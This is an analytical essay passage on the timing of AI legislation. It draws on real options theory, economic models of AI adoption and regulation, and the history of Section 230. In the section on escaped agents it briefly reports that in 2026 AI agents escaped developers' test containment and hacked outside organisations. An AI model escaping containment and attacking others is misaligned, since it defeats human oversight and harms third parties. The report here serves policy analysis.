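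The harm that a law is meant to prevent may be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that the unrecoverable cost of a policy favours waiting, while lasting environmental damage favours acting now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it can recommend acting too early or too late.

In an example from Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether that figure will be $10 or $30 from then on, which are equally likely. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion, so it is justified under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the expected net benefit is $87 million higher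 if the government waits and acts only if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds an expected $1.243 billion in pollution damage.

Small changes reverse this result. If the pollutant decays by 1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, the damage lasts longer and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. Acting now is also worth $98 million more if the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. Being able to recover less than 62.5 per cent makes no difference, because the government would then keep the policy even after good news. A law that is only slightly reversible may be no better, for this purpose, than an irreversible one.

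Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for either waiting or acting. When Pindyck changes the possible damage from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40, the worst case gets worse, but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. The average damage is unchanged, and waiting now avoids a bigger mistake if the damage turns out to be low. New evidence of danger usually raises the average as well, which favours acting sooner. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that does not know whether damage is on a rising or a falling trend. Larger random fluctuations lead the government to act later on average, but steeper possible trends lead it to act earlier. Frontier AI seems closer to the case of the steep, unknown trend.

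Pindyck's reason for favouring delay under uncertainty applies only partly to AI. He argues that adopting an environmental policy commits society to a whole future of lower emissions, whereas a short delay adds only a little pollution. Some harms from AI may also build up gradually. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model during even a short delay, society permanently loses control of that model.

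### A worked example

In this invented case, frontier AI developers already follow a safety practice voluntarily, and a legislature is considering making it compulsory. The practice has a 50 per cent chance of being the right control. Payoffs are relative to leaving the practice voluntary, which counts as zero.

Legislating now gains society 100 if the practice is right. It loses society 60 if the practice is wrong, because companies waste effort on it and neglect better safeguards. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so legislating now is better than never legislating.

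Now suppose that waiting a year will reveal whether the practice is right. If it is right, the legislature passes the law a year late and society gains 80. If it is wrong, the legislature passes nothing and the payoff is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, twice as much as legislating now.

If legislators learned nothing during the year, they would face the same odds as before, and passing the law would then yield 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10. Learning raises the value of waiting from 10 to 40, so the quasi-option value is 30. Delay alone reduces the value of legislating without new information from 20 to 10, so the net advantage of waiting is 30 − 10 = 20.

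Traeger calls the remaining 10 the simple option value, meaning the value of being able to act later even without new information. He shows that acting now is better only if its expected value exceeds the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value. Here, 20 is less than 10 + 30, so the legislature should wait.

### What would reverse the choice

Waiting is worth less if the legislature may lose its chance to act. Let q be the probability that the law can no longer pass next year, perhaps because its opponents have gained influence or because Congress has barred states from passing such laws. Waiting is then worth 40(1 − q), and legislating now is better if q exceeds 0.5.

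The year may also reveal nothing about the question. If the probability of this is r, waiting is worth 40(1 − r) + 10r, or 40 − 30r, and legislating now is better when r exceeds two thirds.

Together, these doubts can make waiting worth less than legislating now, even when neither would do so alone. If there is a 30 per cent chance of losing the vote and an independent 40 per cent chance of learning nothing, waiting is worth 0.7 × 28 = 19.6, compared with 20 for legislating now.

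In the example, irreversible harm is part of the loss from delay. If the practice is right, waiting a year reduces the gain from 100 to 80. If the delay instead reduced the gain by more than 60, for instance because a dangerous model escaped control in the meantime, waiting would be worth less than 20.

Legislators can also make the law easier to undo. Suppose a sunset clause, under which the law lapses unless legislators renew it, cuts the loss from a wrong rule from 60 to 10. Legislating now is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, more than the 40 from waiting. The quasi-option value falls from 30 to 5, because information is worth less when a mistake does less damage. The sunset clause changes the decision only if it cuts the loss to below 20. The calculation assumes that legislators renew the law if it is right and let it lapse if it is wrong.

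| Situation | Legislate now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The year reveals the answer | 20 | 40 |
| The year reveals nothing | 20 | 10 |
| The law has a 60% chance of becoming impossible to pass | 20 | 16 |
| The year has an 80% chance of revealing nothing | 20 | 16 |
| Delay costs 70 of the 100 if the practice is right | 20 | 15 |
| A reliable sunset cuts the loss from a wrong rule to 10 | 45 | 40 |

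All these figures assume that legislators will learn the answer whether or not they pass the law. If they could learn it only by trying the law, they would gain no information by waiting.

### Rinehart's case for not passing AI bills

Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) uses real options to argue against hurried AI legislation. He thinks the best response to the pacing problem in a new market is often to wait and see where problems arise. He says regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. When judging a new rule, they should therefore consider the flexibility they would lose as well as the rule's immediate benefits.

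He adds that waiting would not leave AI ungoverned. By his count, the US federal government already had more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and powers to recall products. He accepts that companies dislike not knowing what rules will come, and thinks this helps explain why large technology firms ask for federal laws. But he warns that badly designed state laws could be worse than the uncertainty they are meant to remove.

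Rinehart's basic point is sound. In the worked example, a legislature that compared acting now only with never acting would pass the law and miss the better choice. However, the only drawback of waiting he discusses is uncertainty for companies. He does not consider the chance that the option will expire, or any harm that might occur in the meantime. His argument therefore treats q as zero and a year's delay as nearly harmless.

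*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, repeats a warning from management research that a postponed decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses and a meaningful decision to make then. Frontier AI law only partly meets these conditions.

A legislature's option to act later is less secure than an investor's. An investor with a share option can insist on buying the shares, but a legislature needs a majority to act, and a regulator cannot reserve authority that no statute has given it. States have kept their option fairly well so far. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws since Rinehart's essay. Congress has not, although Rinehart says speculative risks should be handled at the federal level. The state laws are mostly about transparency, so they are weak evidence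 of how long a legislature could wait and still pass a licensing law.

The losses from waiting have no clear limit either, unlike those of an investor who buys a share option and can lose only its price. While a legislature waits, developers may publish dangerous weights. The example also measures every payoff against a baseline in which companies continue the practice. If some of them drop it, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, leaving it voluntary becomes more dangerous, and so does delaying a law.

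Rinehart does not say when to review the evidence or what finding would later justify a law, so legislators could repeat the argument for waiting every year. Real options theory can supply a threshold for acting. In the more general model in Pindyck's 2001 paper, the government keeps watching the damage and acts when it reaches a critical level. Under his main assumptions, a policy's benefits have to be more than twice its costs before the government should adopt it, which is a demanding test but one that a policy can pass.

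Rinehart also writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection depends on incident reports and outside tests, so postponing all AI bills would delay some of the information legislators are supposed to be waiting for.

Winter and Bullock also want to keep options open, and they expect taxpayers to pay for the preparation. In the example, this spending would reduce both the chance of being unable to act next year and the chance of having learned nothing.

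### Real options in lawmaking

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004) describes a law as a partly irreversible investment with uncertain benefits. Legislators can postpone it, but they forgo its benefits while they wait. According to Fagan and Khan's summary, the paper's model favours delay when the costs of lawmaking are unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising over time, and its short-term benefits are small. Licensing of frontier AI might meet these conditions if research were settling how safe a model has to be. Incident reporting fits them less well, because the records are useful from the first year.

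*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats imprecise wording as a form of flexibility and concludes that the less precise a law is, the less time legislators should wait before passing it. But vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, so a vague law passed early may be difficult to enforce.

If rules really are reversible, the theory can even favour taking a risk. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, cited by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, argues that when two reversible policies have similar expected benefits, an agency should choose the one with more uncertain results, because it can keep the policy if it does well and repeal it if it does badly. The centre, which wants US agencies to use real options analysis widely, also notes that the method does not always recommend waiting.

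Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the method to AI. They treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. This is more realistic than a choice between one complete law and none, because a government can begin with a modest rule and strengthen it later. The difference also matters for the theory, because Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some results about option value need modifying when a planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

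### When nobody knows the odds

The worked example depends on a 50 per cent chance that nobody could have measured. Break-even analysis, another method that Gibson and Tang consider, partly avoids this problem, because legislators only calculate how high the probability would have to be to change their decision. With the payoffs in the example, legislating now is better than never legislating if the practice has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being right, but better than waiting a year for the answer only if the chance exceeds 75 per cent. Legislators whose estimates range from 40 to 70 per cent can therefore decide to wait without agreeing on a figure. They could not do so if their estimates ranged from 60 to 90 per cent, because some would be above 75 per cent and others below it.

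Break-even analysis is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose waiting also allows a small chance of a disaster that would cost 2,000 and that the law would have prevented. If the chance is half a per cent, the value of waiting falls from 40 to 30, and the legislature should still wait. If it is 2 per cent, the value of waiting falls to zero, and the legislature should act at once. Experts on AI risk have no record of similar disasters to help them judge whether the chance is half a per cent or 2 per cent. The size of the loss is just as uncertain, and doubling it would have the same effect as doubling the probability.

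The model also assumes one decision-maker who recognises the answer and acts on it, but legislators may disagree about what the evidence shows. The companies that the law would bind also control much of that evidence, so r depends partly on them.

Gibson and Tang conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI regulation because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. They recommend erring on the side of caution, monitoring the results and being willing to reopen decisions. This recommendation depends on their judgement that too little regulation would be the worse mistake. Someone who thinks an entrenched bad law would be worse could accept the same theory and prefer to wait.

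## Learning by waiting and learning by use

A year's delay is worth little if nobody learns anything during it. Some evidence about a new technology arrives as time passes, because researchers publish studies or no disaster happens, but other evidence appears only when people use the technology. Since 2023, economists have built several models of AI that differ mainly in where they assume the evidence comes from, and these models lead to different conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI. Those conclusions are about adoption, so they need some adapting before they apply to the timing of a law.

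### When time alone brings the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, first circulated in 2023) models an economy divided into sectors. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case every sector using it suffers damage and some of them cannot go back to the old one.

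In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it is equally likely to strike in any year, so each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. With a disaster rate of 0.1 a year, ten such years reduce the probability that a disaster is coming from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also think that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

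A government that wants the best result for society should let a sector adopt the new technology only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. It is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would strike (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η) and the loss to a sector that is stuck (in brackets). The bracketed loss is the value of the old technology's future output minus the value of the new technology's future output after damage δ. The discount rate, ρ, makes future amounts count for less, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

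Suppose a sector has an output weight α of 1, an old quality of 1 and a new quality of 1.2. The discount rate is 5 per cent, the old technology grows by 1 per cent a year and the new one by 3 per cent. Damage is 2, the chance of being stuck is 0.5 and the disaster rate is 0.1. Switching to the new technology gains the sector 0.2 a year. If the sector gets stuck, it loses old output worth 1/0.04 = 25 and suffers net damage worth 1.2/0.02 = 60, a total of 85. The expected loss is μ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 85 = 4.25μ, so adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below about 4.7 per cent.

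That limit rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one, while the probability of disaster falls. If the probability starts at 20 per cent, the sector should adopt the new technology after a little over nine years without a disaster.

A private company would adopt the technology much sooner. If it bore only half the damage, it would adopt once the probability fell below 16 per cent at today's qualities, and starting from 20 per cent it would wait little more than a year. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ between sectors, or by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A uniform tax can delay adoption, but it cannot change which sectors adopt first. That matters if some of the most harmful uses do little harm to their users. Their example is a social media platform that profits from disinformation that harms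 democracy.

### Why faster progress can call for more caution

If the new technology grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 3, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate halves, so the net damage to a stuck sector doubles from 60 to 120. The total loss is then 145, the expected loss is 7.25μ, and the limit falls to about 2.8 per cent. A sector starting from 20 per cent should wait almost twelve years, even though it gives up a better technology while it waits.

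One reason is that damage grows with the technology's abilities. An AI system that writes more convincing text, for instance, also produces more convincing disinformation. Another is that most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of it, whereas getting stuck with a harmful technology affects all of it.

The result depends on the damage exceeding the technology's output. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume smaller damage, faster growth justifies more adoption, as most people would expect. Someone who thinks AI's harms will be modest can therefore accept the model and still favour faster adoption.

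In their numerical example, the discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology get stuck with it. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. They start with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser disasters. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

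These figures illustrate the mechanism but are poor guides to policy, since nobody has good estimates of the inputs. The learning assumption is also doubtful for frontier AI. The model counts years without harm from a weak system as evidence about a much stronger one. But a new system may be able to do something dangerous that no earlier system could, so a harm-free record should reassure people less than the formula implies.

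### When harm shows up only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption. He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning", and doubts that it can reveal harms that depend on how people react. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making assessment harder, or it may give them better ways to learn, and a laboratory can't easily show which effect will be larger. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change people's behaviour later. Advance testing works better for products such as medicines, whose effects in use are much like their effects in tests.

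His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b wherever people use it, but if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm, and full adoption is certain to reveal it. A ban has no quasi-option value in this model because people learn nothing about the harm while it lasts.

If the government can withdraw AI after bad news, adopting it everywhere is worthwhile when

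b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and w is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves safe. With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below one third. A government that learns by use should accept a probability of up to about 49 per cent. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a higher limit because of a wrong sign in the last step of the algebra.)

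The case for speed weakens if the government cannot withdraw AI. The table uses the same numbers to show how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. Its last column assumes that people learn from laboratory tests that detect a harmful technology 80 per cent of the time.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab tests, irreversible |
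|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All | All | 78% | None until tested |
| 35% | None | All | 46% | None until tested |
| 60% | None | None | None | None until tested |

At 35 per cent, a government that could learn nothing would reject AI, but one that could reverse its decision should try AI everywhere. If it cannot reverse the decision, it should try AI in slightly less than half the economy. At 25 per cent, a government that would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should hold some of it back if it cannot reverse the decision. Good laboratory tests justify waiting in all three cases, because they give the government most of the information without the risk.

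Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of the argument, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. That is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a pause. But Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, where early harm can serve as a warning. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that damage in the first period is limited, and learning by use is a very poor method if the first clear sign of danger could be a pandemic.

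In a later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) considers two rival designs for a technology. People learn about a design only by using it, so a regulator who bans the leading one pushes them towards an alternative whose dangers are still unknown. He finds that making developers pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a design in advance.

### Testing, liability and optimistic developers

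A test on a small group of users yields some of the evidence from real use with less of the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who first decides how novel to make an AI system. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects on other people are more uncertain. In the model, unregulated developers make systems that are too novel and test them too little, because they ignore most of the harm to others.

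Requiring a regulator's approval before release does not fully solve this problem, because developers still design systems that are too risky. Liability would solve it if developers could pay for any amount of damage, but limited liability protects a company's owners from losses beyond what they have invested, so they can ignore the worst outcomes. Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining liability with compulsory testing came close to the best result when tests were cheap. Under this policy, developers would not need permission to release a system.

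The paper's latest version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), concludes instead that a regulator should decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The conclusion changed mainly because the new model assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who sincerely believes that a system is harmless expects to pay no damages, so liability does not affect the decision to release it. A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what developers believed, but developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

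Two assumptions make approval look better in the 2026 model. The model takes the system's design as given, so it leaves out the excessive novelty that made approval insufficient in 2023. It also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, compulsory approval delays useful products, but the model counts the delay as a gain. The choice between liability and approval therefore depends partly on whether the regulator or the developers are more likely to be wrong, which the model settles by assumption.

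Guerreiro and colleagues say that many people once found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which shows that a developer may run such a trial without a law requiring it. In their model, unregulated developers also run trials, but with more users than is best for society.

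### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators rarely know what a company will learn about its own technology, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that gives society the best result in the worst case. Their answer is a fixed fee and a hard quota, under which the company can develop the technology freely up to a certain level and must then stop.

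The quota protects against what they call weak optimism. A company may go a long time without bad news and become just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax on each step of development may not prevent this, and the resulting harm can be arbitrarily large. If the regulator is learning too, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's confidence that the technology is safe.

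*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by use. In each period a company chooses a level of technology, which it can never lower later. The level can mean how far the company develops a system or how widely it deploys one. Raising the level produces evidence, and so does staying at the same level for longer. The two can interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for years.

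The company also has too much appetite for risk, because it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator therefore works out what it would do if it ran the company itself, using only its own information, and makes that plan the maximum. For example, the regulator might allow one million users in the first year and ten million in the second, but keep the limit at one million if bad evidence appeared. The company could always grow more slowly.

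The proof that the speed limit gives the best guarantee has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit guarantees at least that result. The company cannot go faster than the regulator's plan, and it will go slower only if it has a good reason. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, any reason strong enough to slow it down also justifies the slower pace for society.

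Other policies can offer the same guarantee, such as one that adds a charge for stopping short of the limit. But the regulator would later want to drop the charge, because it would rather let the company stop after discovering a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adjustable speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace with a policy that is never worse and sometimes better. This is useful because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence the change.

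A policy with the best worst-case outcome may still do poorly on average. A poorly informed and pessimistic regulator would set a low limit and hold back a safe technology for years. The regulator also has to measure the level it is limiting. Officials can count users fairly easily, but they cannot count dangerous abilities, and training compute is becoming a less accurate guide to them. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training looks premature in hindsight.

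Slower scaling can also help by giving people time to prevent harm as well as learn about it. The model can include this by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, but in practice someone has to use that time to make it safe.

### What the escaped agents taught, and how

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests and hacked other organisations. This was learning by use, although no customer was involved. The companies learned that their containment was inadequate by running the agents, and would not have learned it by waiting another year without running them.

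The companies had meant to learn in the laboratory, but their tests harmed outsiders. This contradicts the models, in which laboratory learning is harmless. In the 2026 model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the harm during a trial is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial is fairly safe. But an agent that can break into other computers may do serious damage even if nobody outside the company is using it. A law that applies only from release would not cover this danger, so tests need their own security rules.

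European officials depended on what the companies disclosed and had to ask for more, whereas in most of the models the government sees the evidence as soon as it exists.

### From adopting a technology to passing a law

In these models, the government waits by holding the technology back, but while a legislature waits to pass a law, companies continue to release AI systems and customers continue to adopt them. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delaying adoption therefore supports restrictions, which usually require a law. Legislators who cite it as a reason to postpone legislation are misreading it.

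The case for rapid adoption also depends on law. Gans assumes that the government notices harm and, in his reversible case, can withdraw the technology. In practice, governments need incident reports to notice many harms and legal powers to order a withdrawal. Without them, society takes the risks of learning by use but may not learn from it. People who want fast adoption for Gans's reasons should therefore want incident reporting duties and withdrawal powers early, though they can still object to licences that slow releases down.

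Legislators can also learn about the law itself by waiting or by use. Waiting lets them read new research and watch what happens elsewhere. But some government has to try the law before they can discover whether auditors will find real faults, or whether companies will write vaguer safety frameworks once the law binds them. The European Union learned how long its technical standards would take only after it had built its high-risk rules around them.

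Gans's reasoning applies fairly well to legislation. If legislators can easily repeal a law, they may reasonably try it even when it is somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed. If they can't, they have a reason to start with a few companies, a single duty, or a supervised trial such as a regulatory sandbox. Gans also notes that one country's experience with AI teaches others, which usually means that countries produce too little of it. The same is true of legislation. Congress can learn from California's mistakes without passing a law of its own, so it has a reason to let California go first. If every legislature waited for another to go first, none would learn anything.

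The models' percentages and decades do not apply to AI law, because they depend on growth rates and damages that have no obvious equivalent in a statute. The models also leave out elections and lobbying. Their governments can act whenever the evidence justifies it, but a real legislature may no longer have the votes by then.

Another difficulty with the speed limit is that its guarantee requires a regulator who adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. A legislature that writes a fixed number into a statute loses that guarantee unless it lets an agency change the number.

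## Early internet policy and Section 230

Both sides of the American debate over when to regulate AI cite the early internet. People who want to wait say that restraint in the 1990s let the industry grow, while those who want to act now say that Congress left social media alone until it was too powerful to change. Neither account fits the history very well, partly because one of the period's most important decisions was a law that Congress passed when the web was only a few years old.

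### The Prodigy problem

Early online services let subscribers post messages on bulletin boards, and courts had to decide who was responsible when a message was defamatory. A newspaper is liable as the publisher of a damaging falsehood it prints, while a newsstand that sells the paper is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the falsehood. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a newsstand because it had no editorial control over the publication in question. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to remove offensive messages.

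The two rulings discouraged online services from moderating, because a company that removed some bad messages risked lawsuits over the ones it missed, while a company that never looked was fairly safe. Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward", and he and Ron Wyden proposed an amendment to reverse it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Congress passed it in February 1996 as Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act. The Act also restricted indecent material online, but the Supreme Court struck down two of those restrictions in 1997.

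Section 230 bars courts from treating a service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects services from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A company remains responsible for content it creates or helps to develop, and the immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

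### How Zeran widened the immunity

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at a Seattle number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, and he couldn't change his number because he ran a business from home. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued the company for negligence.

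Zeran argued that Section 230 only stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher, and that AOL still had the duty of a distributor, such as a newsstand, to act once it knew about a problem. The argument was reasonable, since the statute mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors. The appeals court rejected it in November 1997. In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote that Congress had wanted to keep government interference to a minimum and had chosen not to deter harmful speech by making intermediaries liable for it. According to ITIF's *The Exceptions to Section 230* (2021), services are therefore protected even if they knowingly distribute illegal content from others.

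Most other appeals courts followed *Zeran*, though the Congressional Research Service notes signs of a retreat in some recent cases. Cox had told the House that he wanted to protect "computer Good Samaritans" who screened material for their customers. The courts extended the protection to companies that acted slowly or not at all. Any short statute passed early carries this risk, because judges have to apply it to situations its drafters never discussed, and their interpretation can become as hard to change as the text.

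### The 1997 framework

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which told federal agencies to let the private sector lead and to encourage self-regulation. This was a policy of forbearance, a deliberate decision not to regulate for the time being. The White House cited the pacing problem as a reason, warning that rules for the internet were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted".

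The administration wanted to act on some issues without waiting. It supported stronger copyright treaties and action against online fraud. It also wanted countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". This concern about tariffs is an example of Collingridge's power problem, because governments that had come to rely on the revenue would be reluctant to give it up.

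The White House preferred to let companies regulate themselves on privacy but said that "we will reevaluate this policy" if self-regulation did not protect people effectively. It was firmer about data collected from children, and Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission examined a sample of commercial websites and found that only about a fifth followed all four of its basic privacy practices, at least in part. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a law that would protect adults too, but Congress did not pass one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Jerry Moran still regretted the lack of comprehensive privacy protection at a Senate hearing in May 2025.

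A government agency reviewed the evidence and concluded that self-regulation was not enough, but nothing obliged Congress to respond. Meanwhile, companies built a large advertising business on personal data, so each year they had more to lose from a privacy law.

### Immunity is a law too

Congress intervened within nine months of the Prodigy decision, barring states from imposing liability that conflicted with Section 230. If it had left the internet alone, state courts would have kept working out who was responsible for online messages, and a higher court might have overruled Prodigy.

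The immunity also reduced what legislators could learn. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents and explain themselves in public. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of federal decisions up to September 2009 that found courts had resolved almost all Section 230 disputes before trial. Many of these claims were probably weak, but the strong ones ended early too.

In 1997 the United States had two similar-looking policies, but one was much easier for a government to correct. A new president could have withdrawn the framework's instructions to agencies in a day. Changing Section 230 required a majority in both houses of Congress. By January 2024 Congress had amended it only twice, in 1998 to make services tell customers about parental controls and again in 2018.

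### Did restraint build the industry?

Thierer has told Congress several times that the hands-off approach to the early internet worked. In September 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he credited the decisions of the 1990s with letting digital technology be "born free" and making the United States the leader in almost every part of computing and digital commerce. A year earlier, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”* (2024), he contrasted the American approach with Europe's "heavy-handed technocratic mandates". Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare much more actively than Thierer does, but they also think the hands-off approach to the internet has turned out better than the Audio Home Recording Act.

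Immunity could have helped because a small company hosting millions of messages cannot check them all, and a single large lawsuit might bankrupt it. The law professor Anupam Chander made a detailed case along these lines in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014).

Measuring the effect is harder, because Section 230 applied to the whole country at once and left no comparison group. In one of the more careful studies of liability and investment, the economist Josh Lerner (2011) examined a different rule, a 2008 federal appeals court decision that reduced the copyright risk for companies that store recordings remotely for their customers. Venture capital investment in American cloud computing companies then rose relative to investment in Europe, by an estimated $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. The finding suggests that investors respond to legal risk. But it concerns copyright,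 which Section 230 does not cover, and the comparison covers the years of the financial crisis, when other things were also changing in both places.

The contrast with Europe is weaker than it sounds. The European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 also protected companies that host other people's content, as long as they removed illegal material once they knew about it. The main difference on liability was that American hosts stayed protected even if they ignored complaints, because the court had rejected Zeran's reading of Section 230, which was close to the European rule. American companies also had more venture capital and a huge market with a single language and legal system. Some protection for hosts probably helped the industry grow, but there is much less reason to believe that the industry needed protection for companies that ignored complaints.

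### What the senators regretted

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and an IBM executive. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing an AI imitation of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the risks became real. Marcus agreed that many bad decisions about social media had "got locked in". Senator Chris Coons complained that Congress had struggled even to open the platforms' algorithms to outsiders.

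Lindsey Graham described a mother who asked a company three times to stop the bullying of her child, as its terms of use promised. She got no answer, the child died by suicide, and the family could not sue because of an existing law, Section 230, passed in 1996. Zeran's experience was similar.

Senator Dick Durbin recalled that Congress had decided to absolve the industry of liability "for a period of time as it came into being". But Section 230 has no time limit, so Congress did not have to vote on it again after Facebook and YouTube had replaced bulletin boards. The senators were right that Congress had been slow to add duties for social media companies. They said less about how Section 230 had already removed liability as one of the ordinary pressures on those companies to be careful.

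Social media probably did not become too strong to regulate either, though its entrenchment made laws slower and harder to pass. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, but the session ended without a House vote. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and so had civil liberties groups, who feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid trouble. The US Constitution's protection of speech also limits what Congress can require. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Both laws impose duties on the same large American companies.

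The information problem remained unsolved when the power problem emerged. Two decades after Facebook launched, researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health.

### FOSTA: a late correction

The 2018 Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, shows how a late correction can go wrong. It removed Section 230 immunity for certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote prostitution. The Senate passed it 97 to 2, which suggests that Congress can narrow even an old immunity when the harm is vivid enough.

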